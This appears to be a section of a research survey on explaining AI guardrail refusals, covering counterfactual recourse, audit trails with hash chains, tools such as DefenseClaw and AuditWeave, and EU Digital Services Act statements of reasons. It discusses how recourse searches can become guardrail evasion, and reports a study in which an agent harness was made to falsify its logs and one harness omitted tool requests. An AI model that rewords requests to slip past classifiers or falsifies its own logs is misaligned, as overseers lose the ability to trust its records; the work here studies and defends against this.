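The best results came from calculating the reasons and having the model put them into words. Three small models averaged 95% this way. Giving them only the smallest change that would lead to approval was less reliable, at 58% to 90%, partly because a reader with just one route to approval gets nothing if the model garbles it. An organisation that owns the decision function therefore has little excuse for letting a model guess the reasons, though a company that buys a stage from a supplier may not have the whole function.

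### Carrying out the advice

Recourse validity is a lenient measure because it requires only that some change to the cited facts would reverse the denial, even if the explanation never suggests that change. Arunkumar V therefore also extracted the changes that explanations proposed, applied them to the request and reran the decision function.

When three small models had to explain what should change, 81% to 86% of their explanations proposed something specific enough to try, but only 17% to 21% of all the explanations led to the request being allowed. The advice worked in 59% to 64% of the explanations that passed the recourse test and in at most 2% of those that failed it, so passing the test is almost necessary for the advice to work. When the prompt included the smallest working change, the models' advice worked in 30% to 69% of explanations. In a wider trial, 13 models wrote to the person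 directly, and their advice worked in 8% to 56% of explanations. These figures are less certain than the others because nobody has checked by hand how accurately the proposed changes were extracted.

The study also used six language models as stand-ins for human readers and had them choose which facts to change. When given one correct reason, the models chose facts that dealt with every reason for the denial in 1% to 4% of trials. When given all the reasons, they did so in 11% to 96%. The study didn't test human readers, who might be more or less suspicious of a short explanation.

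### Rules that override and reinforce one another

In the bank's pipeline any block is final, so useful advice is always about removing blocks. Other pipelines have rules that can overrule a block, such as the list of harmless patterns in *SAFESHIELD*, so advice can also be about satisfying one of those rules.

In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) work out counterfactuals for such rules in smart homes and offices. Each rule has conditions, an action and a priority, and when several rules apply, the one with the highest priority takes effect. The person asking has in mind a particular result that didn't happen, called the foil. It may not have happened because no rule that would have produced it was active, or because a higher-priority rule pre-empted one that was.

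A counterfactual explanation can be additive, identifying a missing event that would have triggered a rule producing the foil, or subtractive, identifying an event without which the opposing rule would have stayed inactive. Subtraction can fail if another rule reinforces the condition. For example, switching off a device achieves nothing if a rule immediately switches it on again, so the explanation must also cover that rule. Switching back to Claude Fable 5 after a fallback can fail in a similar way.

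In the paper's main example, Alice finds a lamp on when she wanted it off. Two active rules turn it on, one because it is after 5 p.m. (priority 4) and the other because the sun has set (priority 2). Two inactive rules would turn it off, one if it is sunny (priority 1) and the other if the room is empty (priority 3). The system can't change the time or the weather, so it explains, "The lamp would have been off if the room had been empty."

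With those priorities the explanation is wrong. An empty room would activate the rule with priority 3, but the lamp would stay on. The 5 p.m. rule overrides that rule if higher numbers take precedence, and the sunset rule overrides it if lower numbers do. The housing family had the same problem, but researchers wrote this example to illustrate correct advice. Running the four rules once with the room empty would have exposed the mistake.

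Trapp and colleagues choose among possible explanations by first discarding changes that nobody can make, if better ones exist. They then favour explanations that need few changes, have few side effects, and focus on recent events and on what was unusual. They exclude any explanation that needs more than three changes, which keeps explanations readable. But the denials with four or more reasons in Arunkumar V's study needed 4.5 changes on average, so the same limit in a guardrail would often leave such denials without a valid explanation.

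Seventeen people, recruited through personal contacts, compared these counterfactuals with ordinary causal explanations in six illustrated scenes. Neither kind did better overall. People found the causal explanations much easier to read (4.24 out of 5, against 2.94) but rated the content of the counterfactuals slightly higher (3.65 against 3.53). They tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactuals when they wanted to change the situation. The researchers told them that every explanation was correct, so the study measured which explanations people liked, not whether the advice works.

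Overriding rules also suggest a way to make explanations simpler. Suppose the bank let an employee approve any question despite the pipeline's blocks. Its policy would become

(scores too high **or** unverified investment question) **and** no employee approval.

Every reason now includes the missing approval. By the hitting-set argument, telling the customer "an employee can approve this question" would be enough to give them recourse, however many stages had blocked the request, provided the employee is willing. The employee would need a list of all the reasons, but the customer wouldn't.

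### Classifiers have no short list of facts

A housing application has about ten facts that matter, whereas a guardrail classifier takes in a whole text. Treating the classifier's score as a single fact makes the calculation easy, as with the bank, but nobody can act on advice to lower their score.

Words could serve as the facts instead. Wachter and colleagues mention an earlier method that removes words from web pages until a classifier no longer labels them "adult". Applied to a whole pipeline, the method would find deletions that get a question through. But a 20-word question has more than a million possible sets of deletions, and people usually rephrase a question rather than delete parts of it, which makes the options practically unlimited.

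Proving that something is a reason is even harder. One success is enough to show that a change works, but showing that certain facts guarantee a denial requires checking that it holds for every combination of values the other facts could take. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (Geng, Schleich and Suciu, 2022) gives the example of a model with 34 features and explanations that use 10 of them. If each feature had only two possible values, checking whether changes to the 10 could help would take at most 1,024 attempts, while checking whether the 10 guarantee the result would mean trying nearly 17 million combinations of the other 24.

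Using counterfactuals to test a proposed reason reduces the work. The software holds the facts in the reason fixed and searches for any other change that reverses the decision. If it finds one, the reason was incomplete, so the software adds one of the changed facts to the reason and tries again. Two earlier tools took shortcuts, and on a set of census data, 97.4% of the rules from one and about 87% of those from the other had exceptions. Auditors should treat reasons from tools that take such shortcuts as guesses.

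Even a correct counterfactual for a classifier can be unreliable advice. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that such advice assumes that the model stays the same over time, that it responds consistently in one direction, and that the suggested changes correspond to real actions. Guardrails can violate all three assumptions. Anthropic's retraining of its biology classifier changed the result for many questions within weeks, and a rewording that lowers one classifier's score can raise another's. Wachter and colleagues suggest that an organisation could promise to honour its advice for a fixed period. A bank might do that for a question about pensions, but a company is unlikely to do it for a classifier that attackers are probing.

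The practice of testing advice before giving it does carry over. The bank could mark the customer as verified in a test copy, reword the question as its message suggests, and send the question through every stage. This would show whether the advice works today, though it wouldn't find all the reasons for the denial. If the verdict depends on the model's answer, as with Anthropic's exchange classifier, the bank would need several runs.

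### When recourse is evasion

Recourse validity concerns what changes would get a request through while keeping its goal the same. Such changes correct a false positive when the question is harmless, but they amount to a jailbreak when the request is for help making a weapon.

The definition avoids this in theory. If a policy forbids the goal itself, no explanation can give recourse, and the honest message is that rewording won't help. But a classifier only estimates the goal from the text, so a search for versions of a request that pass will find some that the policy still forbids. Wachter and colleagues note that researchers already use the same techniques to fool image classifiers, with what are called "adversarial perturbations". They still think that if organisations limit how many counterfactuals they give, counterfactuals are less likely than full disclosure to let people game a system.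 For a chatbot, the limit would have to apply across requests, because an attacker who gets one counterfactual per refusal can collect more by getting refused again.

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* also finds a tension between making such explanations useful and keeping the model hidden. Arunkumar V would resolve it according to the type of system. Naming every reason for an access-control denial helps an adversary explore the policy, while omitting a reason for a benefit denial makes an applicant lose time and money. The study recommends that explanations of benefit decisions name every reason or at least mention that more than one applies.

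That last option suits guardrails because some reasons help an evader more than others. The bank can safely name the identity check, since a customer who completes it has done what the bank wanted. Naming the phrase that raised a score is riskier, because an evader can easily replace it. The bank could tell its customer to verify their identity, add that an automated check on the wording also stopped the question, and offer a review by an employee who can overrule that check. The customer would then know that verification alone might not be enough, and an evader would learn only that the wording mattered.

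## Audit trails for language models

To list every reason for a past denial, an auditor needs the policy, the component versions and the facts about the customer as they stood at the time. Organisations often scatter this information across several systems or never record it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes putting it in an audit trail, a chronological, tamper-evident record of events and decisions. Like decision provenance, the trail connects data to the components that used it, but it also includes the approvals behind each change.

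One example is BankGPT, a hypothetical assistant that answers mortgage questions. A customer follows its advice, and the bank's underwriters later judge the recommended mortgage unsuitable. Investigators want to know which version of the model answered, which instructions and settings were active, who approved the release, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many organisations, they would have to piece this together from configuration files, engineering tools and email threads.

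### What the trail records

The trail covers a model's whole life. The right-hand column gives a question that each stage's entries could help answer about BankGPT.

| Stage | Entries | Question for BankGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Sources and licences of the data, filtering, training settings, release decision | What material shaped the model that the bank bought? |
| Choosing a base model | Exact version, the provider's documentation, intended and excluded uses, owner | Did the provider warn against financial advice? |
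| Adaptation and testing | Versions of datasets, prompts and guardrails, test results, conditions of release | Did anyone test for unsuitable recommendations? |
| Deployment | What was live, where and when, its settings, who could change it | Which version answered this customer? |
| Operation | Usage, recurring checks, guardrail activity, complaints, fixes | Had other customers complained? |

Some entries record human decisions. An approval authorises an item such as a dataset or release, a risk waiver permits an exception to the usual controls, and an attestation is a formal statement, for instance that testing is complete. Each entry records who was responsible, their reasons and any conditions. If the invented bank had lowered its second classifier's threshold from 0.75 to 0.70, ordinary version history would show the new number, while an approval entry would also show who accepted the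 extra refusals and why.

### Emitters, store and auditor's tools

Small pieces of code called emitters attach to software that the company already uses and write an entry in the audit trail when an event occurs. Training software might emit "FineTuneStart", and the system that releases new versions might emit "DeploymentCompleted". All entries share a few core fields, including identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, so an auditor can collect the entries about one deployment from many systems.

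The suggested entries include "GuardrailTriggered" but nothing for a guardrail that passed a request or never ran. At the invented bank, the trail would contain the classifier's block but no record of the rule on unverified customers. Companies can add their own types of entry, so the bank could add ones for these cases.

The store accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Companies that won't share their raw logs can exchange signed references instead. For example, the supplier of the bank's second classifier could publish a signed entry with the classifier's version and a fingerprint of its file. An auditor could then confirm that the bank's log refers to the same classifier, but would still need the supplier's cooperation to examine it.

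The auditor's tools check that the entries are intact, put the entries for one deployment in order, compare two releases, and export evidence. The trail can also record who exported what. A company could add automatic rules, such as one that flags any release without an earlier approval.

### What the implementation showed

Ojewale and colleagues built part of this design as a small Python library. Developers who train models with Hugging Face's software can add a short piece of code to record the training settings and results. Another component logs each request to a running model, storing a fingerprint of the text, the response time and an optional short preview. Managers can enter approvals, waivers and attestations from the command line. A checking function reports how many entries it examined and where it found the first mismatch.

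The library shows that the design is feasible with common tools. It has no dedicated emitter for guardrails, but developers can write guardrail entries with its general logger. Ojewale and colleagues describe the overhead as modest but report no measurements, and they did not test the library with auditors or in a working company. They return to BankGPT only to describe what the trail would contain. Even with that trail, they note, the bank would have to interview staff and analyse its logs to learn why the customer got bad advice, because a trail shows the order of events but not their causes. If bad advice began the day after someone changed a prompt, the change would be a likely cause, but the trail alone couldn't prove it.

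### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, called a hash. Changing the text almost always changes the hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on its own content and on the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry almost always changes the hashes of all later entries too.

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, but simple arithmetic shows the idea. Each new hash comes from multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding a number that represents the new entry, and keeping the last three digits. The bank's log has three entries, with the scores written as whole numbers and the verdict "blocked" as 1.

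| Entry | Content | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First score, 62 | 7 × 0 + 62 = 62 | 062 |
| 2 | Second score, 81 | 7 × 62 + 81 = 515 | 515 |
| 3 | Verdict, 1 | 7 × 515 + 1 = 3,606 | 606 |

Suppose someone later changes the second score to 95 to make the block look better justified. An auditor who recalculates the hash of entry 2 gets 529, but the log contains 515. If the person also changes the logged hash to 529, entry 3 should now have the hash 704, but the log contains 606. To hide the change, they must recalculate every later hash.

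A person with full control of the log can change an entry and recalculate all the hashes after it. The usual defence is to give the latest hash regularly to someone outside the company. If the outsider holds 606 and the log now ends in 704, somebody has rewritten it. The outside copy also protects the end of the log. Recalculating the chain can't do this alone, because if someone removes entry 3, the first two entries still fit together. Ojewale and colleagues nevertheless write that recalculation can confirm that nobody has truncated the trail.

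None of this helps detect an event that the software never recorded. Suppose an employee looked at the request before the verdict and recommended allowing it. If the software had recorded this as a 2, the new entry's hash would have been 607 and the verdict's 250. Deleting the recommendation later would leave a verdict whose hash doesn't follow from 515. But if the software never recorded the recommendation, the log is the one in the table, where every hash is correct and the outsider's copy of 606 matches.

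### AuditWeave and the evidence beneath one conclusion

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) builds on this work with a library for reviewers who want to find the evidence behind a particular conclusion. The library has six types of entry: source, retrieval, transformation, inference, decision and attestation. Each entry links to the earlier entries it depended on, so the software can follow the links backwards and list the evidence in order. The same trail can cover an AI model's answer and the spreadsheet calculations it relied on.

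For the bank's refusal, the links would lead from the verdict to the two scores and then to the customer's question. They would not lead to the customer's missing identity check, because the rule that uses it never ran. AuditWeave's backward search therefore finds what produced a verdict but misses other reasons that would have produced the same one.

Nakrani found that recording an entry took 22.42 microseconds, 93 times as long as adding plain data to a list but a tiny fraction of the time a language model takes to answer. The time per entry was about 27 microseconds in a log of 10,000 entries and 39 in a log of 100,000, so it isn't quite as constant as Nakrani suggests. Checking all 100,000 entries took 1.21 seconds. At that rate, checking a day's log of ten million entries would take about two minutes.

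Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted or inserted entries in 2,000 trials, and the library's check detected the tampering every time. As Nakrani acknowledges, this follows from how hash chains work, so the trials mainly confirm that the code has no obvious faults. The library can't detect tampering by someone who controls the storage and recalculates the whole chain. It also depends on the software recording events accurately.

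### A log record for the bank's assistant

The record below uses the core fields from Ojewale and colleagues' format and puts the bank's own information under "details". The hashes are shortened. The record's type is "GuardrailVerdict" instead of "GuardrailTriggered", because the bank would write a record for every request, including those it allows.

```json
{
  "event_id": "evt-20931",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-12T10:14:07Z",
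  "system": "bank-assistant",
  "actor": "guardrail-pipeline",
  "event_type": "GuardrailVerdict",
  "model_id": "assistant-model-3.2",
  "dataset_id": null,
  "deployment_id": "web-14",
  "details": {
    "request_hash": "7c1e...",
    "request_text": "restricted-store/20931",
    "delete_text_after": "2027-05-12",
    "identity_verified": false,
    "pipeline_version": "2.8",
    "combination_rule": "any block blocks; stop at first block",
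    "stages": [
      {"name": "first classifier", "version": "1.4",
       "score": 0.62, "threshold": 0.50, "result": "escalate"},
      {"name": "second classifier", "version": "3.1",
       "score": 0.81, "threshold": 0.70, "result": "block"},
      {"name": "investment rule", "version": "7",
       "result": "not run", "cause": "early exit"}
    ],
    "verdict": "block",
    "message_sent": "safety-filter-notice-2"
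  },
  "prev_hash": "b20d...",
  "curr_hash": "e94a..."
}
```

With this record, an auditor can find the reason missing from the bank's original log. The investment rule didn't run, but the record includes its version and the customer's status. The auditor can look up version 7, read the customer's question in the restricted store, and work out that the rule would also have blocked the question. The message field shows that the bank told the customer only about the safety filter.

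The record contains the customer's status at the time, not a pointer to the account, because the customer may complete the identity check before complaining, and a pointer would then lead to the wrong answer.

### W3C PROV and OpenTelemetry

If every company invented its own fields, an auditor would have to learn a new format for each supplier in a pipeline. Two existing standards cover much of the bank's record. One is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) sets out its model of how people, activities and things produced a piece of data. Things such as a document or a score are called entities. DCMI, a metadata organisation, defines an activity as something that occurs over a period of time and acts on or with entities, and an agent as something that bears responsibility. Standard relations such as "used" and "was generated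 by" connect them.

OpenTelemetry is an open standard that engineers use to monitor software. It records each operation as a span, with a start time, an end time and a list of attributes. A span can have child spans for the steps within it.

| Part of the bank's record | In PROV | In OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's question and status | Entities that the stages used | Attributes, preferably without the text itself |
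| A stage that ran | Activity | Child span |
| Score and result | Entities that the stage generated | Attributes of that span |
| Stage version and threshold | Entities that the stage used | Attributes of that span |
| Bank or supplier | Agent | Attribute naming the service |
| Combination rule | Entity that the final step used | Custom attribute of the parent span |
| Stage that did not run | No activity, so it needs a separate note | No span, so it needs a custom attribute |

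The last row is awkward because both standards mainly describe things that happened. A missing span could mean that the stage never ran, that its emitter failed, or that the company kept only a sample of its spans to save money. Sampling is fine for finding slow stages, but it doesn't help a customer whose request fell outside the sample.

The AI parts of OpenTelemetry are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* marks the format for model calls as "Development", and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the AI conventions had no official release as of August 21, 2026. Companies are adding their own extensions. Microsoft recommends making each guardrail's span a child of the operation it protects, and allows several such spans when guardrails run in a chain. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* requires only the risk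 category and severity. It has optional fields for a policy's name and version, a risk score and a decision, but no field for the threshold. NVIDIA has an optional, experimental version of its guardrail software that also emits OpenTelemetry spans. A separate international standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970, was still a final draft in September 2026.

### Replaying a verdict

Some parts of a pipeline are easier to replay than others. The combination rule needs no model, so an auditor can check years later that a score of 0.81 against a threshold of 0.70 produces a block. Replaying a classifier requires the version used at the time, which the bank can keep for its own models but may not have for a supplier's.

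An unchanged language-model judge can give different verdicts on the same text. Suppose a judge blocks a particular question one time in ten, and blocked it when a customer asked. An auditor who replays the question 20 times has a 12% chance of seeing no blocks. That result would not show that the bank had falsified its log, but it would suggest that the customer could have got an answer by asking again, which the customer may want to know.

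Cisco's *DefenseClaw*, a security layer for the AI agent software OpenClaw, illustrates other difficulties. It checks a request for known patterns, can send it to a language-model judge, combines the findings, removes those the operator has chosen to suppress, and applies a written policy. Cisco promises that the same input and settings will always produce the same verdict, "barring judge non-determinism".

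To save time, DefenseClaw reuses a judge's result if it receives identical input again within a set period, 30 seconds by default. An auditor who sent the same question 20 times in quick succession could get the same cached judgment each time and conclude that the judge was perfectly consistent. The auditor would need to turn off the cache or let it expire between attempts.

DefenseClaw can also strip secrets before the judge receives the text. Replaying the original text without the same stripping rules would give the judge different input. Files, search results and earlier messages cause a similar problem, because a judge may have based its decision on material that has since changed or disappeared.

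The outcome also depends on operating settings. DefenseClaw starts in "observe" mode, which records blocks as alerts without enforcing them, so a log entry for a block doesn't prove that anyone was refused. When a check fails with an error, the operator's settings determine whether the request goes through. One Cisco document gives the judge a default limit of 1.5 seconds to answer, while another gives it 30 seconds for a full check and 5 for a narrower one. If a late answer counts as an error, an auditor would have to know which limit applied.

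Some verdicts will therefore be impossible to replay. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes ten questions that a decision record should answer, and accepts an explicit statement that nobody can derive the decision again, as long as it gives the cause. The bank might give the cause as "the supplier withdrew version 3.1 in March". This modest requirement would stop a reader from assuming that a new model's answer shows what the old model did.

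### Keeping hashes instead of requests

Cisco states that the DefenseClaw pipeline never stores request bodies permanently and writes only hashes and optional redacted fingerprints to disk. This protects privacy, but an auditor cannot replay a disputed request from the log. The same is true of the metrics in *Persona Guardrail*.

Cisco's *Audit store* lists audit-record columns for the time, action, policy, software version and a hash of the content, among others. According to Cisco's *Redaction*, the system keeps rule names, severity and confidence, but replaces sensitive text with a placeholder that gives its length and, unless the text is short, a brief hash. An auditor could therefore learn which rule matched but not whether the match was sensible. The published layout has no column for the previous entry's hash, so the table itself has no hash chain that would break if someone with database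 access changed a row.

A hash is still useful if the customer kept a copy of the request. The auditor can hash the copy and compare the result with the hash in the log. This works only if the copy is exact, since one extra space changes the hash. The auditor also needs to know whether the software hashed the text before or after tidying it up.

Hashes don't always hide what people wrote. Someone who suspects that a customer asked a particular question can hash that question and look for a match. A computer can hash every possible ten-digit phone number within minutes, so it is sensible to leave out the hashes of short values. As an exception to the rule on storing text, DefenseClaw keeps the judge's raw responses on the operator's own system by default, and these may quote the request when they explain the decision.

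NeuralTrust, another guardrail supplier, stores the requests it checks and warns that anyone who can open a workspace's activity page can read the prompt that led to a finding until the retention period ends. The sample record for the bank is a compromise.

| What the company keeps | What an auditor can do | Who can read the request |
|---|---|---|
| A hash only | Confirm an exact copy that the customer supplies | Nobody, unless they guess the text |
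| Full text in the general log | Read and replay it | Anyone with access to the log |
| A hash in the trail, with the text in a restricted store for six months | Read and replay it for six months, then confirm copies | A few authorised people |

The last arrangement suits the bank, whose customers may reveal their savings or debts but may also need to dispute a refusal. Because the hash chain contains only a hash of the text, the bank can delete the text on time without breaking the chain, which would be impossible if the chain contained the full text. However, a customer who complains after seven months and has no copy of the question can no longer get a full investigation.

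### Which claims a log can support

Companies also make general claims about their systems, such as "a person approves every external email". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) calls a claim auditable only if someone has specified four things before checking it: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the obtainable records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the records support the claim, contradict it, or leave it undecidable.

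They apply this to six common claims.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What records still can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed agent is the one we documented | Matching versions of the model, tools and controls | Whether the model's documentation covers those controls |
| Every external action is logged | Comparison with an independent record | Whether an action avoided every recorded route |
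| A person approves every external transmission | A separately recorded approval for each action and its details | What the approver understood |
| The agent follows a given policy | The policy in force, applied to the records above | Whether it obeyed rules about meaning, such as "reveal no identifying information" |
| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | An outside checkpoint and a record the agent doesn't write | Events that neither record covers |
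| Our test shows that the agent catches excessive permissions | The tested version, a repeat run and comparison with a trivial method | Whether the result applies elsewhere |

In one invented example, an agent emails documents for a firm. The policy requires a person to approve the recipient and attachment in advance, and a separate server records the approvals. For one email, a user clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the server has no record of an approval. If the server's log is complete, that email contradicts the firm's claim that it followed the policy. For another email, the firm has lost the server's log from the hour in question. That log might have contained an approval, so the answer is "undecidable", and the loss of the log is a separate failing.

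The firm's mail gateway recorded four emails, but the agent's signed log contains only three. Zhao and colleagues use a short proof to show why the log alone could not establish whether the agent sent only approved emails. The proof compares two versions of the same month. In one, the agent sent two approved emails and logged both. In the other, it also sent a third without approval and didn't log it. The two logs are identical, so anyone who relies only on the log must reach the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable". Signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the latest hash don't change this, because the unlogged email affects none of them.

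An auditor can disprove a claim about every action with one well-documented exception. Supporting the claim is harder, because the auditor needs an independent record that would have revealed any exception. A bank, for example, could compare its guardrail pipeline's log with its web server's. If the web server delivered 412 refusals in a month and the pipeline logged 409, three are missing from the pipeline's log.

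The proof depends on which records count as independent. Zhao and colleagues treat the agent and the team that runs it as the audited party, and accept records from other teams in the same firm. That may be enough for an internal audit, but a regulator investigating the whole bank has less reason to trust the web server's log, because the bank writes that too.

### What a second record reveals

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested these ideas on coding agents. The program that runs such an agent passes messages between the model and its tools and also writes the log. None of the 16 agent frameworks examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing agents and likewise found few reports of tamper-evident records.

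Dai and colleagues made one harness falsify its log in 28 runs, leaving out the model's reply in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The harness's own hash chain looked valid every time. A separate record, written by software that the harness couldn't control, exposed all 28 falsifications. It captured the traffic between the harness and the model, the programs that ran, and the files that changed. It also revealed that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had left out some of the model's requests to use tools in 19 of 28 runs, a fault that nobody had planted.

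Comparing the two records automatically worked much better than careful reading for finding altered logs. When the researchers altered one passage in each of 115 logs, one language model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals, and another flagged 85% and 42%. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%. The automatic comparison, with rules fixed in advance, found 64 of 66 alterations in a new set of runs and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

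Until the researchers added a fix, an attacker who knew the rules could get past the comparison by repeating a genuine sentence from the log. The method also relies on whoever runs the second record. To check this, the researchers obtained the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and all matched.

A guardrail pipeline can't always rely on the model provider in this way. If the bank's classifiers block a question before it reaches the model, the provider has nothing to compare. The independent record has to start where the question enters the bank's systems.

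### How people respond to record-keeping

People have to write some audit trail entries themselves, such as the reasons for approvals and waivers, and they know that somebody may read them later. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe et al., 2025) examined how such requirements change the work being documented. It surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems.

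In the survey, 87% said their organisations automatically recorded information about their systems, and 47% also kept some records by hand. Fifty-eight respondents said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them considered the changes positive. About 22% said employees had changed their behaviour, for example by taking more care over customers' details.

But 23 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues who made "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets, then reversed them after the audit. Chappidi and colleagues list other ways people might undermine records, such as delaying entries, choosing favourable categories or falsifying information. Brandes says respondents had seen colleagues do these things, but the survey presents them as possibilities.

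The respondents came from an online recruitment service, most had no more than five years' experience, and they were describing their own workplaces, so the figures don't show how often people manipulate records. The survey also wasn't specifically about guardrails. But the figures do suggest that a company should expect some resistance when it introduces an audit trail. Sixteen per cent said their organisation had to record things it would rather not, and the same share had found problems in their records, including missing details and irrelevant information.

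An append-only trail would have preserved both sets of mass changes, so an auditor could have found them. But it wouldn't help if employees learned to write something acceptable the first time. A manager at the bank who lowered a threshold because a competitor had done so could enter "to reduce customer risk" as the reason, and the hash chain would protect that false reason just as it would a true one.

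## Statements of reasons under the EU Digital Services Act

Audit trails help investigators, but the person affected by a restriction rarely sees them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, requires some companies to explain each restriction directly to that person, in what Article 17 calls a statement of reasons.

### Who must explain, and what

Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information for users at their request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these include cloud providers and web hosts as well as marketplaces, app stores and social networks. A hosting service must send a statement when it restricts a user because it considers the user's content illegal or contrary to its terms and conditions. Restrictions include removing or demoting a post, stopping payments and suspending an account. The statement must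 give:

- the restriction and, where relevant, the countries it covers and how long it lasts
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
- any use of automated means, whether to find the content or to decide what to do about it
- the legal or contractual ground, and why the content falls under it
- the ways to challenge the decision

The statement of reasons must also be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that the act does not define this standard further, which leaves companies to decide how much detail to give.

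Article 17 doesn't clearly cover a chatbot's refusal to answer. The invented bank's assistant declined to answer a question, but it didn't remove or hide anything the customer had posted. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large online search engines in August 2026. That listing brings extra duties, but it doesn't by itself make ChatGPT a hosting service. A company that took down an image or custom chatbot a user had published on its site would be much more likely to owe that user a statement of reasons.

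### Two ways to challenge a decision

Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms, meaning hosting services that also make users' content public. Small companies are mostly exempt.

Under Article 20, a platform must let users complain electronically and free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the response, and the platform can't rely on automated means alone. A guardrail pipeline can therefore remove a post without human involvement, but it can't reject a complaint about the removal without human supervision.

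Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) counts eleven such bodies. All of them are currently free for users, and the platform pays even if it wins. The bodies' decisions aren't binding, and the user can still go to court.

### The user's notice and the public entry

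Article 24(5) also requires online platforms to send every statement to the Commission's public Transparency Database. The public entry contains less information than the notice sent to the affected user.

| | Notice to the user | Entry in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Who must provide it | All hosting services | Online platforms, except small ones |
| Who can read it | The user | Anyone |
| Personal data | Allowed | Forbidden |
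| The restricted content | The user usually has it | Left out |
| Ways to challenge the decision | Required | Left out |
| How long it is available | As long as the user keeps it | Searchable for 180 days, downloadable for 540, then archived |

The Commission leaves the ways to challenge a decision out of its database of statements of reasons because they matter only to the person who receives the notice. It also leaves out the moderated content, so an auditor can use the database to study how a platform describes its decisions but can't rerun them. If a user files a complaint at the end of the six-month window, the entry will soon disappear from the search page, and an auditor would then have to find it in the daily download files.

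### What a decision record should contain

In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes sets a general test for records like these. A decision record is sufficient if it is true and if a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can do four things with it:

- explain why someone or something received a certain status, such as "removed" or "approved"
- bound that status, meaning work out how far anyone may rely on it
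- re-derive the decision, or see exactly why that is impossible
- challenge it

Brandes derives ten questions from these uses by asking, for each question, what a reader could no longer do if a record answered only the other nine. For example, a company might approve a photograph for one web page in three countries for six months. If the record doesn't list what the approval excludes, a colleague may put the photograph in a paid advertisement. If it doesn't show that the approval depends on a licence, nobody will notice when the approval lapses.

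The table lists the ten questions and the results of two tests that Brandes ran with them. The third column shows grades for the database's schema, the list of fields that every entry can contain, and the last column shows grades for 25 real entries.

| Question | Needed to | Schema | Entries that answer fully / partly / not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What did someone assert, and who? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Partial | 7 / 18 / 0 |
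| 2. Why was the matter unsettled? | Explain, bound | None | 0 / 1 / 24 |
| 3. What material did the decision rest on? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Full | 7 / 18 / 0 |
| 4. Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | Full | 25 / 0 / 0 |
| 5. Which rule applied, and how? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Full | 7 / 18 / 0 |
| 6. What status resulted, where and for how long? | All four | Full | 25 / 0 / 0 |
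| 7. What does the status not establish? | Bound | Partial | 0 / 5 / 20 |
| 8. What must stay true for it to hold? | Bound, challenge | None | 1 / 0 / 24 |
| 9. Can anyone re-derive the decision? | Re-derive | None | 0 / 0 / 25 |
| 10. Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | Challenge | None | 0 / 0 / 25 |

Question 10 is unanswered because the Commission chose to leave information about redress out of the public entries. The notices that users received must include this information, but Brandes didn't examine them.

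### Complete, useful, true and right

Brandes distinguishes four properties that are easy to confuse. *Conformance* means that the record has the right structure, with no empty fields or contradictory dates, and software can check it. *Adequacy* means that the answers are specific enough to use, which a reader has to judge. *Fidelity* means that the record is true, which can only be checked against something outside it, such as a log that someone else wrote. *Merits* refers to whether the decision was right. A sufficient record must have adequacy and fidelity, but the decision it describes can still be wrong.

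Two invented records show the difference. In the first, a reviewer decides how to label a dataset item after annotators split two to one, but the record lists their vote as unanimous. It reads well and passes every automatic check, and only the annotation software's log would expose the false count. The second accurately describes a mistaken decision. The system flagged a change to a clinical trial's goals that was made before the trial started, although the rule covers only changes made after patients began to enrol. The record gives the rule and both dates, so a reader can find the mistake and learn where to send an objection. An accurate record of a mistake is therefore more useful to an affected person than a well-written record that hides one.

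### How the tests worked

To find out what software can check, Brandes wrote three fictional records and made 164 defective copies, each with one fault. Fifty-one lacked a required section, 60 had an empty answer, 23 lacked a field required for their subject area, and 30 had contradictory parts. The standard method, which checks a record against a schema, rejected all 51 copies with a missing section and accepted the other 113. It also accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were blank.

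Three further checks caught the remaining faults, but Brandes had designed both the checks and the faults, so their success was guaranteed. The accepted blank record is better evidence because it shows that a company can pass a format check without explaining anything.

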